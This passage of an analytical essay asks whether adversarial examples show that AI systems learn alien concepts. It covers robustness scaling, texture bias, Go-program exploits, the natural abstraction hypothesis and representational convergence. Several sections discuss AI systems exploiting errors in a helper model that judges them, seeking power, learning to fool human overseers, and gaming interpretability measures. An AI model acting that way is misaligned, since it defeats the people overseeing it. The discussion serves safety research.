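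Freiesleben comes closer to premise 3 by arguing that some cues should count more than others. Even if a classifier detects a gibbon-like texture in a panda's fur, the animal's shape should outweigh the texture. A network that gives the texture more weight uses the cues differently from people, and this changes which pictures it classifies as gibbons.

### Whether classifiers have concepts at all

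Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts much of what Buckner says about science but doubts that current networks have concepts, alien or otherwise. On the fairly modest view Boge adopts, a concept is a stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. Alex, a research parrot, seemed to meet this standard, since it could answer questions about whether two unfamiliar objects were the same in colour or in shape.

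Boge argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in some tasks but not in others. This requirement is easy to meet, since Boge allows that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there.

Boge considers it contrived to suggest that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. If a wanted criminal got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, nobody would explain this by saying that the officer had alien concepts. According to Boge, training only makes a network's activations correlate with certain patterns of pixels, and a perturbation destroys that correlation.

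The police analogy leaves out the relabelling result. Suppose the same kind of make-up fooled officers everywhere, and recruits who had studied only made-up faces with the wrong names could recognise the real people without make-up. We would conclude that the police were using a real feature of faces that the rest of us miss. But we would not have to conclude that they had a different concept of the person they were looking for, so Boge's doubt about premise 3 remains reasonable.

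The unfamiliar patterns that networks use are just as much of a problem if networks have no concepts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Boge worries about an "Actually Smart Hans", a network that succeeds by using real patterns for which no person has a concept. If the network has only proxies for concepts, it probably could not explain those patterns to scientists.

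### What happens when cues conflict

If a system corrects itself when its cues conflict, that would be evidence that it has a standard beyond those cues. Allen (1999) proposed a similar test for animals in *Animal Concepts Revisited*. An animal that can tell trees from other things may not have a concept of a tree. The evidence is stronger if the animal also notices some of its own mistakes and learns from them, because this suggests that it can compare how something looks now with some independent standard.

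Ordinary image classifiers can tell things apart, but they do not meet the other two conditions. The training program corrects their mistakes using labels, usually supplied by people, and the classifiers normally stop learning once training ends.

An adversarial example already contains conflicting evidence, since the visible shape indicates a panda and the fragile pattern indicates a gibbon. A wrong first answer proves little, because the loudspeaker fooled the listener too. The response to further evidence is more informative. Buckner notes that rotating an image or removing noise from it defeated some attacks, especially early ones such as the altered panda, although researchers soon found more resilient attacks. But each rotated or cleaned-up version comes from the same altered image, and the network does not compare its answers to them.

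A better test would show a system the altered photograph, then several unaltered photographs that it knows are of the same animal, and then ask about the altered one again. If the system changed its answer and also relied less on the fragile pattern in later photographs of other animals, without anyone giving it the right labels, it would seem to have been using the pattern as a cue. The changed answer alone would not show this, since a program that took a majority vote over the pictures would change its answer too. If the system accepted that all the pictures showed one animal but still called that animal a gibbon only in the altered one, the pattern would seem to be part of its gibbon category.

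A standard classifier cannot take this test, because it classifies one picture at a time and cannot represent that two pictures show the same animal. If a concept is just the set of images that a system puts in a class, premise 3 is true of standard classifiers. But if having a concept also requires a standard that the system could use to identify its own answers as wrong, standard classifiers have no concept of a panda that could differ from ours.

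## Whether the finding carries over to larger models and to human values

Premise 4 extends the argument from image classifiers to more capable systems, and from classes such as "panda" to the concepts that alignment depends on, such as harm and deception. Researchers can test the first extension by measuring how models change as they get larger. The second rests mostly on analogy, and even if the analogy is good, a difference in categories might not be dangerous.

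### Whether more computing power removes the squiggles

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was developing a plan to start with a limited AI assistant that people could check, then use it to build steadily more capable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult, criticised the plan in a comment on *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary of it. One of his two main disagreements was about how easy it is to make machine learning robust.

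Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but break the labelling that people think they have taught. He accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking. But he doubted that anyone would have a competitive method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build general AI this way, and he thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. He also didn't think a stronger optimiser would solve the problem, because one that could recover the detailed boundary of a human category from labelled examples would be too powerful for us to assume that it was neutral, as we can with gradient descent.

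Christiano guessed that robustness mainly requires a bigger network. A network must be larger and train on more data to classify every perturbed version of a natural image correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Both predictions could come true, because "enough" capacity and data might be more than anyone can obtain. Christiano also meant perturbations of natural images, whereas Yudkowsky meant any input a powerful intelligence could find. The difference matters because the robust networks Reznik and colleagues tested gave conflicting outputs with high confidence for pictures that were probably very different from their training photographs.

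Zack Davis returned to the dispute in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) and leaned cautiously towards Christiano. Early writers on alignment had feared that a designer would leave one thing out of an AI's values, with catastrophic results. Davis thought this was becoming less likely, since image generators draw faces with nostrils and language models put English adjectives in the usual order without anyone programming the rule. For him, the remaining danger was a learned function that is right about nearly all natural inputs but wrong about the unnatural ones that a powerful search finds.

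Two results made Davis more hopeful about that danger. The robust digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues held up well until the changes reached an $\ell_2$ size of about 4. At that size, the attack mostly redrew the digits, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Gaziv and colleagues also showed that large perturbations made with robust networks change what people see. Davis concluded that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remedy them. But both results show only that changing the picture in a way people would notice is often the easiest way to fool a robust network, not that it is the only way.

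### Treating symptoms

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, disagreed in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Dai thought adversarial examples show that ordinary networks put too much weight on fine detail and answer confidently even when the detail and the overall shape point to different classes. In Dai's view, adversarial training makes a network put less weight on certain features but doesn't fix whatever led it to learn differently from people.

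The analysis by Ilyas and colleagues of two clouds of points fits that description, since adversarial training there only changed the weighting. Giving fragile patterns less weight solves the problem if the problem is that networks rely on them, but not if it is that networks cannot recognise a conflict between two kinds of evidence.

Dai also objected that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each altered input, and that both are missing when the task is to judge whether a situation is good. Researchers can set a perturbation budget for images, but an AI that searches for highly rated plans may change anything. Correct labels are also much harder to supply for plans than for photographs. Asking people to judge each case would be slow and expensive, and people may have adversarial examples of their own.

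The first of these worries has some evidence behind it even within vision. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites work showing a trade-off between resisting small pixel changes and resisting spatial ones, such as rotations. It adds that, outside toy problems, nobody had an effective defence against unrestricted changes. A defence designed for one list of attacks may therefore do little against others.

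### Shape and texture

Another commenter replied to Dai that the emphasis on fine detail disappears in large models and seems specific to convolutional networks, the design used in most early image classifiers. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture and combine the outputs layer by layer. The commenter referred to research on texture bias, a tendency to classify an object by its surface pattern rather than its outline.

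Researchers measure this with pictures whose cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. They count how often a network names the shape and how often it names the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

A network that gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 25%. The last 200 answers do not count, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be wrong about many of the pictures.

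People have a shape bias of about 96%. Early convolutional networks mostly followed texture, but in 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 87%, higher than any model before it. Dai wondered whether the improvement came from size or from researchers adjusting the design and training of large models to do well on this test. Dai also noted that it came about a decade after researchers noticed adversarial examples. A similar delay in correcting an AI's values could matter a great deal if the first very powerful systems arrived in the meantime.

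Later results suggest that training matters at least as much as size. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with roughly a thousandth as many parameters as that transformer, on images that changed during training to mimic how a child's eyesight matures. The network had a higher shape bias than every other kind of model in the study, including vision transformers and models that combine vision with language, and came close to human levels. For comparison, children aged four to six chose the shape 88% of the time.

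But ordinary training does not reliably produce this result. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested standard vision networks on small pictures with conflicting cues and found that they still mostly followed texture. Using language to guide training shifted them considerably towards shape. The experiment was small, so it does not contradict the result for the 22-billion-parameter model, but it does show that texture bias still occurs.

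Even a model that relies on shape may not recognise shapes the way people do. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect at both. The models seemed to depend on associating outlines with kinds of object, which helps with cats and elephants but not with an arbitrary blob.

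Texture bias also differs from reliance on non-robust features. A network that identifies an elephant by its skin texture is using a visible pattern that people consider less important, so it is alien only in that it weighs the evidence differently. A network could lose its texture bias and still rely on patterns that people can't see. The commenter who raised the subject accepted this, saying that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" in the larger models but would look less weird to people.

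### Accuracy under attack

Christiano's prediction is easier to check against robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) developed the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. Before their work, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, but the best accuracy under small $\ell_\infty$ attacks was barely above 70%. Their best network raised robust accuracy to 74%.

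According to their scaling laws, robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and scaling alone would be an impractical way to get far beyond 74%. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the attacks had changed the image so much that it no longer clearly showed its original class, so the last ten percentage points don't reflect a flaw in the networks.

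With enough scale, adversarially trained networks would apparently come close to people on this test, as Christiano expected. But the scale required would be impractical, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. A better training method could reduce the scale required, since the scaling laws describe only the methods that Bartoldson and colleagues studied.

Progress on a harder dataset has also been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. In April 2026 the top network was 75.2% accurate on ordinary photographs and 42.7% accurate under attacks that can change each pixel value by about 8/255. Its training method was published in 2023, and no later entry had ranked higher.

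| Network on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard | Year of method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, no synthetic images | 2020 | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 2023 | 72.6% | 38.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Combination of a standard and a robust network | 2024 | 83.1% | 41.8% |

The two networks from 2023 used the same method, but the larger one, with about seven times as many parameters, was only four points more accurate under attack. The larger design improved much more, by nearly 13 points, between 2020, when researchers trained it without synthetic images, and 2023. Other parts of the method changed too, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the data. The combined system in the last row is also encouraging, because it loses less ordinary accuracy for about the same robustness.

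Language models show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models become more robust with more parameters and data, as earlier research had found for vision models. In their summary, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), they report that scale clearly helped adversarially trained models but did little for models trained only on ordinary text. Adam Gleave, a member of the team, said in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that larger models tended to start out somewhat more robust, and that an attacker had to use more computing power on them for each further increase in success.

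Increasing a model's size therefore helps only a little, but combining it with adversarial training helps more. These language results are weaker evidence about concepts, because people can read the prompts that trick a language model. A successful prompt therefore does not show that the model relies on patterns people cannot perceive. Altered images are closer to the original finding. Stanislav Fort, who later helped measure the dimensions of learned classes, reported in 2024 that some altered images could also mislead multimodal models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The 2026 measurements then showed that noise-like images can match almost any description in CLIP.

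Great skill does not guarantee robustness either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The attacking program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The same attack worked on two other strong Go programs. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they train by playing against opponents and check their moves by searching ahead.

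The Go result is strong evidence that capable systems can have hidden weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they have alien concepts. The rules of Go determine who wins, regardless of anyone's idea of a good position. When KataGo misjudges a position and loses, it makes a mistake by its own standard. A human expert with a blind spot could lose in the same way without having a different concept of winning.

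### From pictures to values

Fort argued in 2024 that adversarial attacks on vision are a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, people try to teach a machine a function that they can apply but cannot write down. In vision, the function maps a scene to the names of the things in it, and in alignment, it maps a situation to a judgement of how good it is. Training works so well on average that people and networks agree on almost every ordinary test. But a deliberate search can easily find failures that random tests miss, as with the spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied.

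Fort considered vision an easier problem than human values because it is more limited and has well-established tests. Larger models had improved at almost everything else, including handling random noise and expressing uncertainty, but small deliberate changes could still fool them. He compared adversarial training to the guardrails on chatbots, since both fix failures one at a time. He reasoned that if researchers cannot solve the problem for images, they have little reason to expect success with values.

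Fort found that when an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a car, the activations in the middle of the network often still look mostly like those for a dog. This complicates the comparison, because the network contains evidence that could correct its answer. A classifier answers in a single pass, but a more capable system might notice the conflict and investigate. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations largely by reflecting, experimenting and talking to one another, rather than by having eyesight that works everywhere.

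The comparison may also understate the difficulty. Another reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that the categories people care about most have smooth boundaries. A tiny change to a business plan can alter what the company does and turn a profit into a loss. Davis answered that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth, and blamed the learning methods for missing it. The reader replied that the irregularities make no difference at most points but matter once an adversary chooses the point.

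If the reader is right, a system could share our concept of a profitable plan and still misjudge some plans badly, as people do, so such errors would not show that its concept was alien. A perturbed image of a panda is different, because anyone can see that it still shows a panda. An argument that extends the image results to human values therefore has to separate cases where an AI has a different concept of harm from cases where the consequences are hard to predict.

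### Strange but reliable enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may well have strange motives but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. He argued this in an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic. Image classifiers are one of his main examples. Adversarial examples show that these classifiers work in a partly non-human way, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. A classifier has to get enough of the relevant pictures right, even if it disagrees with people about some other possible pictures.

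Christiano's supporters had already given a version of this answer. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* asks whether a trained assistant would "essentially still be an alien" and get many details of our values wrong. It answers that the details matter little if the assistant avoids major catastrophes, which people would easily recognise as bad. It then considers the objection that many subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe, and replies that people's own mistakes might too.

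Carlsmith illustrates the point with an invented concept, "schmonesty". Suppose one AI refuses to seize power partly because doing so would require dishonesty. A second AI cares instead about schmonesty, which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is as safe as the first if schmonesty also matches honesty in the dangerous situations it encounters. Similarly, we may have good reason to trust two people who disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest.

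How closely an AI system's concept must match the human one depends on how the system uses it. Carlsmith contrasts recognising unusual pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat can work well for the first task and fail badly at the second. He wants AI systems to use concepts such as honesty mainly for recognition, to rule out unacceptable actions. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

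Carlsmith adds that even an AI that did seek the most schmonest action need not be dangerous. The most honest and the most schmonest thing to say might differ without either involving a takeover. The danger is greater when an AI tries to produce some outcome over the long term, because power is useful for almost any such goal. He therefore asks for an argument that small differences in an AI's rules of conduct would lead to catastrophe. He thinks existing arguments mostly concern small differences in its ultimate goals.

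This is a serious objection to the alarming use of premise 4, but it does not affect Krueger's point about exams, because strange concepts still make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Carlsmith says so himself, and thinks an AI able to destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard of reliability than an image classifier.

### When a search looks for the errors

The usual reply to this kind of reassurance is that ordinary reliability does not last under strong optimisation. Davis argued that a function that judges whether an action looks good can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search, because the search tends to select inputs that the function overrates.

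A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that one candidate plan in a million is harmful but gets a higher rating than any good plan. An AI that considers a single plan has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a harmful one. If it considers $n$ independent plans and takes the highest rated, the chance is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

With ten million plans, that is more than 99.99%. The judge is as accurate as before, but its rare errors are now almost certain to affect the result because the search covers so many plans.

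Using the judge only to reject bad plans does not always avoid this, because the AI's other aims may favour the harmful plans that the judge misses. Suppose the AI chooses the most profitable plan that passes, and one plan in a million is harmful but passes by mistake. If these harmful plans are no more profitable than others, the chance of choosing one stays at about one in a million. But if they are the most profitable of all, the same formula applies, and the AI will almost certainly choose one after considering ten million plans.

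Carlsmith recognises this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that is forbidden to lie finds another way to the same harmful end. He also mentions that an AI's concept of lying might stop applying properly when the AI adopts a new way of describing the world. His answer is partly to limit what AI systems can do, so that fewer harmful plans are available to them. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability than about superintelligent ones, and he thinks we should try hard not to depend on superintelligent systems with strange motives.

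Similar pressure can arise during training. Many alignment methods use a helper model to judge the main system, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates how likely the main system is to exploit the helper's errors. The paper rates this risk as high when the main system is trained to earn the helper's approval, because exploiting an error then improves the main system's score. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main system learns by imitating examples, or when the helper only inspects it after training. These ratings are subjective, but they follow the same principle as the calculation.

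People can correct the helper when they notice that the main system has exploited it. FAR.AI worried that the main system might find new errors faster than people could correct them, or learn to fool the people as well. It therefore favoured alignment methods that work even when some of their parts are vulnerable. In 2023 its researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, 45% that this would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. They would have considered the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if the systems still had many harmless squiggles.

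## What non-robust features mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learning systems converge on the same summaries of the world, including those humans use. It gives a reason to expect that a capable system would sort the world into categories like ours, whereas fears about strange AI values usually assume it would not. If the hypothesis is right, premise 4 fails for the concepts it covers, and the fragile patterns in image classifiers are weak evidence about more capable systems.

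### The three parts of the hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
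- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning systems use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. If $x$ is the full state of a system and $y$ is something far away, a summary $f$ is good enough when

$$P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid f(x))$$

Once we know $f(x)$, the remaining detail in $x$ doesn't help us predict $y$ any better. Wentworth expects such summaries to exist because noise and chaos wipe out most details. For example, when balls bounce around in a closed box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until we can predict only from what stays the same, such as the number of balls and their total energy.

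This matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles. If an AI system had the same concepts, its designers could hope to direct it toward those things.

A pattern can survive noise even if an attacker can destroy it with a tiny change, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up. Natural changes are mostly random, so a fragile pattern in a photograph can remain a reliable sign of a cat.

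A network could, however, use a fragile pattern as evidence that something is a cat and still have the same concept of a cat that people have. Fragile patterns therefore count against the hypothesis only if premise 3 is true, or if the hypothesis also covers the cues that systems use to recognise things.

### One set of concepts or a limited stock

John Maxwell, a reader of Wentworth's work, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, there is one definitive set of abstractions, and we should expect people and AI systems to converge on it. In the "useful" version, good abstractions are few enough that an AI system that learns many of them will probably learn ours too.

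Differences between human cultures already count against the unique version of the hypothesis. Polynesian sailors developed navigation concepts that modern sailors would find hard to follow, and vice versa. Both work, so they may come from the same limited set of useful concepts.

Another reader suggested a way to combine the two versions. Each thing might have one complete summary, and each observer would learn only the parts that its senses and interests make available.

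Non-robust features count most clearly against the unique version, because they are useful patterns that networks find and people don't. The useful version could still be true. If a network detects both a dog's snout and a fragile pattern that people cannot see, it has human concepts along with others. Alignment would still be harder than under the unique version, since someone would have to find the human concepts among the rest and check that the system was using them.

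### The valley of confused abstractions

A commenter in an online discussion of the hypothesis pointed out that networks are about as accurate as people on ImageNet, and argued that if abstractions were a feature of the world, networks and people should also make similar mistakes. The commenter's main evidence that they don't was a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, including a dark, shiny stone that a network labelled a sea lion. Those mistakes are odd but not wholly inhuman, though the commenter thought mistakes on adversarial examples were wholly inhuman.

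Another participant replied that networks that matched people on ImageNet were still far worse than people at other visual tasks. The networks' simplest features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, make sense to people. Their higher-level abstractions are strange, but the participant thought they were simply bad abstractions that work only because ImageNet is so narrow.

Callum McDougall gave a similar defence in a 2021 essay, written during a training programme for alignment researchers. It relies on a sketch by interpretability researcher Chris Olah of how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. In this sketch, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Near human level, their concepts become clearer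 to us, and beyond it they may become alien.

McDougall placed non-robust features in this valley, but for a different reason. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the problem of separating two overlapping clouds of points. Ordinary training puts the boundary close to the centres of the clouds and at an odd angle to the line joining them. McDougall concluded that the geometry of the data leads the classifier to misidentify the dimensions people would consider meaningful. Adversarial training turns the boundary to a more natural-looking angle.

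This reply explains the fragility without alien concepts, but it also weakens the comparison with Olah's valley. Olah's models leave the valley by becoming more capable. The fragile classifier in the two-cloud problem, however, is the best possible one for ordinary points, so a more capable learner given the same data and objective would choose it too.

McDougall partly conceded this, agreeing with Ilyas and colleagues that robust, interpretable models will need human priors and doubting that more data of the same kind would be enough. Many concepts don't show up in still photographs. People learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes, and McDougall suggested this is one reason they rely less on texture than early networks did. One remedy would be to reward networks during training for being interpretable. But McDougall warned that if the hypothesis is false, this could teach them to score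 well on the measure of interpretability while keeping their own concepts.

The commenter who raised the original objection also replied to the idea that networks' concepts are merely bad. If concepts lay on a single scale from worse to better, and networks ranked low for lack of data, then small children should have similarly bad concepts. If networks' concepts instead differed from children's without being uniformly better or worse, that would suggest that several sets of concepts are possible at the same level of ability. The evidence on texture favours the second possibility, at least for early convolutional networks, which mostly relied on texture, while young children mostly rely on shape. However, children have seen years of moving scenes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the kind of data.

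### Wentworth's view and what depends on it

Commenting on the essay, Wentworth gave data more weight than McDougall did, saying that it should completely swamp a system's prior assumptions for an extremely wide range of priors. In the two-cloud problem, though, more data of the same kind would only confirm the fragile classifier. His claim is easier to defend for data as varied as what people experience. He accepted that a culture that has never encountered snow will probably have no concept of it, and that abstractions depend on data in this sense, but he said its members would recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they saw some.

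Wentworth likewise expected an AI system's concepts, even unfamiliar ones, to be of a kind people can use, at least until AI systems have enough computing power for abstractions that cannot fit in a human brain. This view allows for patterns that are alien because people do not perceive or use them. It rules out only patterns that people could not learn to understand, which is the strongest sense of "alien" and the one with the least evidence from image classifiers.

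He gave at least 85% probability to both the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth described what would follow if the hypothesis failed. He supposed, as an extreme case, that nobody could faithfully translate human concepts into an AI system's internal categories. Designers could not give the system human values or make it reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the instructions meant. A system whose goal was to keep humans around would protect its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that version but needed fewer resources. Interpretability would offer only rough correlations. Wentworth thought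 a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI systems will have alien ontologies where it matters.

Yudkowsky's first reply was less sweeping than that description of his view. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, and he expected some agreement with human categories wherever the task is purely to predict the natural world. He expected more disagreement about possible actions, and the most about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI system might have no concept of "easy to understand" if it has nothing like human effort. He counted both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

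One reader answered that any system good at predicting people would need to represent their values, since people's values affect what they do. If so, even reflective human concepts are part of the environment an AI system has to model.

"Panda" and "gibbon" are not reflective concepts, so they belong to the area where even Yudkowsky expects some agreement. If premise 3 is true of image classifiers, it is therefore evidence against convergence where the natural abstraction hypothesis should be most likely to hold. Learning that it is false of them would give little reassurance about reflective concepts, because photographs of animals don't test those.

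### What transfer supports

The findings about fragile patterns bear on different parts of the hypothesis.

| Finding | Part it bears on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns predict the labels of new photographs | Abstractability | Little, since one cat can leave many traces in a photograph |
| Adversarial examples often transfer between supervised networks | Convergence | Supports it among those networks |
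| Fragile patterns are much less useful to networks trained without labels | Convergence | Counts against it across ways of learning |
| Fragile patterns affect people far less than networks | Human-compatibility | Counts against it for these patterns |
| Robust networks' gradients often show recognisable parts | Human-compatibility | Supports it for robust features |

Of these, transfer is the most mixed evidence. It shows that separately trained networks often find the same patterns, as a believer in convergence would expect. But people hardly respond to those patterns, so the networks are converging on something other than human perception. This counts more against the full hypothesis than fragile features unique to each network would, because shared features look more like a stable alternative to human perception than like accidents of training.

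It is less clear how much the world itself explains the agreement. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of 69 network designs by how well adversarial attacks transfer between them. Changing a network's design affected similarity more than changing its random starting point or training settings. Networks therefore share fragile patterns partly because engineers build them alike, and that part of the agreement is not evidence for natural abstractions.

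If adversarial training removes the patterns that depend on a network's design, robust networks might agree more with one another. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found some support for this on CIFAR-10. It measured how far two networks ignore the same changes to an image, and found that after adversarial training even networks of different designs had a lot in common. Other researchers went further that year, proposing that robust networks trained for the same task all learn similar representations. If that were true, one could argue that robust features are the natural abstractions and that fragile ones are a by-product of ordinary training.

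Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that this is only partly right. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by several measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the trend mostly disappeared for ordinary photographs, but it held on all three datasets for images rebuilt to contain only the features one of the networks uses.

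As networks became more robust, they agreed less often on the class of an ordinary photograph. Robust networks are less accurate, which gives them more room to disagree, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more even though they became less accurate. The original disagreement seems to have come mainly from how the last layer turned similar representations into classes.

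These networks represented photographs similarly but sorted them differently, whereas the two birdwatchers used different cues and agreed on every bird. Whether two systems use the same features therefore does not determine whether they form the same categories.

### Evidence that representations converge

A comment on McDougall's essay points to interpretability research, where the same idea is called "universality". According to the comment, researchers find both the same features and the same circuits, meaning the connections that compute those features, in different vision networks. Klabunde and colleagues list similar findings for language models, in which certain components with recognisable functions recur across many models. They also list evidence against universality, including networks of similar design and training that behave quite differently.

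McDougall's best example was CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", much as some neurons in the human brain respond to a particular celebrity. This supports human-compatibility, but people wrote the descriptions that CLIP learned from. A system trained on human writing may share our concepts because they help it predict what we write, whether or not they are natural. Despite having this neuron, CLIP can also match noise-like images to almost any description.

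*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim of convergence, proposing that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists the paper among the outputs of work on natural abstractions.

Huh and colleagues compared models by asking which items each one treats as similar. For every item $i$ in a collection of $n$, they found the $k$ items nearest to it in each model's representation. If $A_i$ is the set of neighbours in one model and $B_i$ the set in the other, the average share of neighbours in common is

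$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}|A_i\cap B_i|$$

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. The same method can compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. One proposed explanation is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so general training leaves less room for differences. Shah used much the same reasoning in 2019 to predict that broadly trained systems would settle on human-like features.

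Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to find. Long lists of activations can look alike by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers in which to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and noted the score $\tau$ that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score $s$ to

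$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big\}$$

A raw score of 0.40 becomes only about 0.08 if $\tau$ is 0.35. This correction lowered the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but left it near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

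You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this compares two things at once, since the overall measures also depend on distances. They built a measure of overall structure that ignores distances. It links the closest items first until every item is connected, then counts the links that two models share. By this measure, larger models did become more alike after correction. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the trend. The measure still partly reflects local structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links.

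The test most damaging to the broad claim measured whether models agree on fine detail. The original comparison used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million. In the small collection, a vision model and a language model shared about 1.35 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. In the largest, they shared about 0.08. Pairs of vision models still agreed well, as did pairs of language models. For a captioned picture of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

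Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the original upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. They concluded that models of images and of text share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. This supports a modest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about concepts like "car". It gives weaker support to the idea that systems with different senses will draw the boundaries of those concepts in the same places.

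Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a similarity score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design or from the measure. Among trained models, agreement was concentrated in input processing and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

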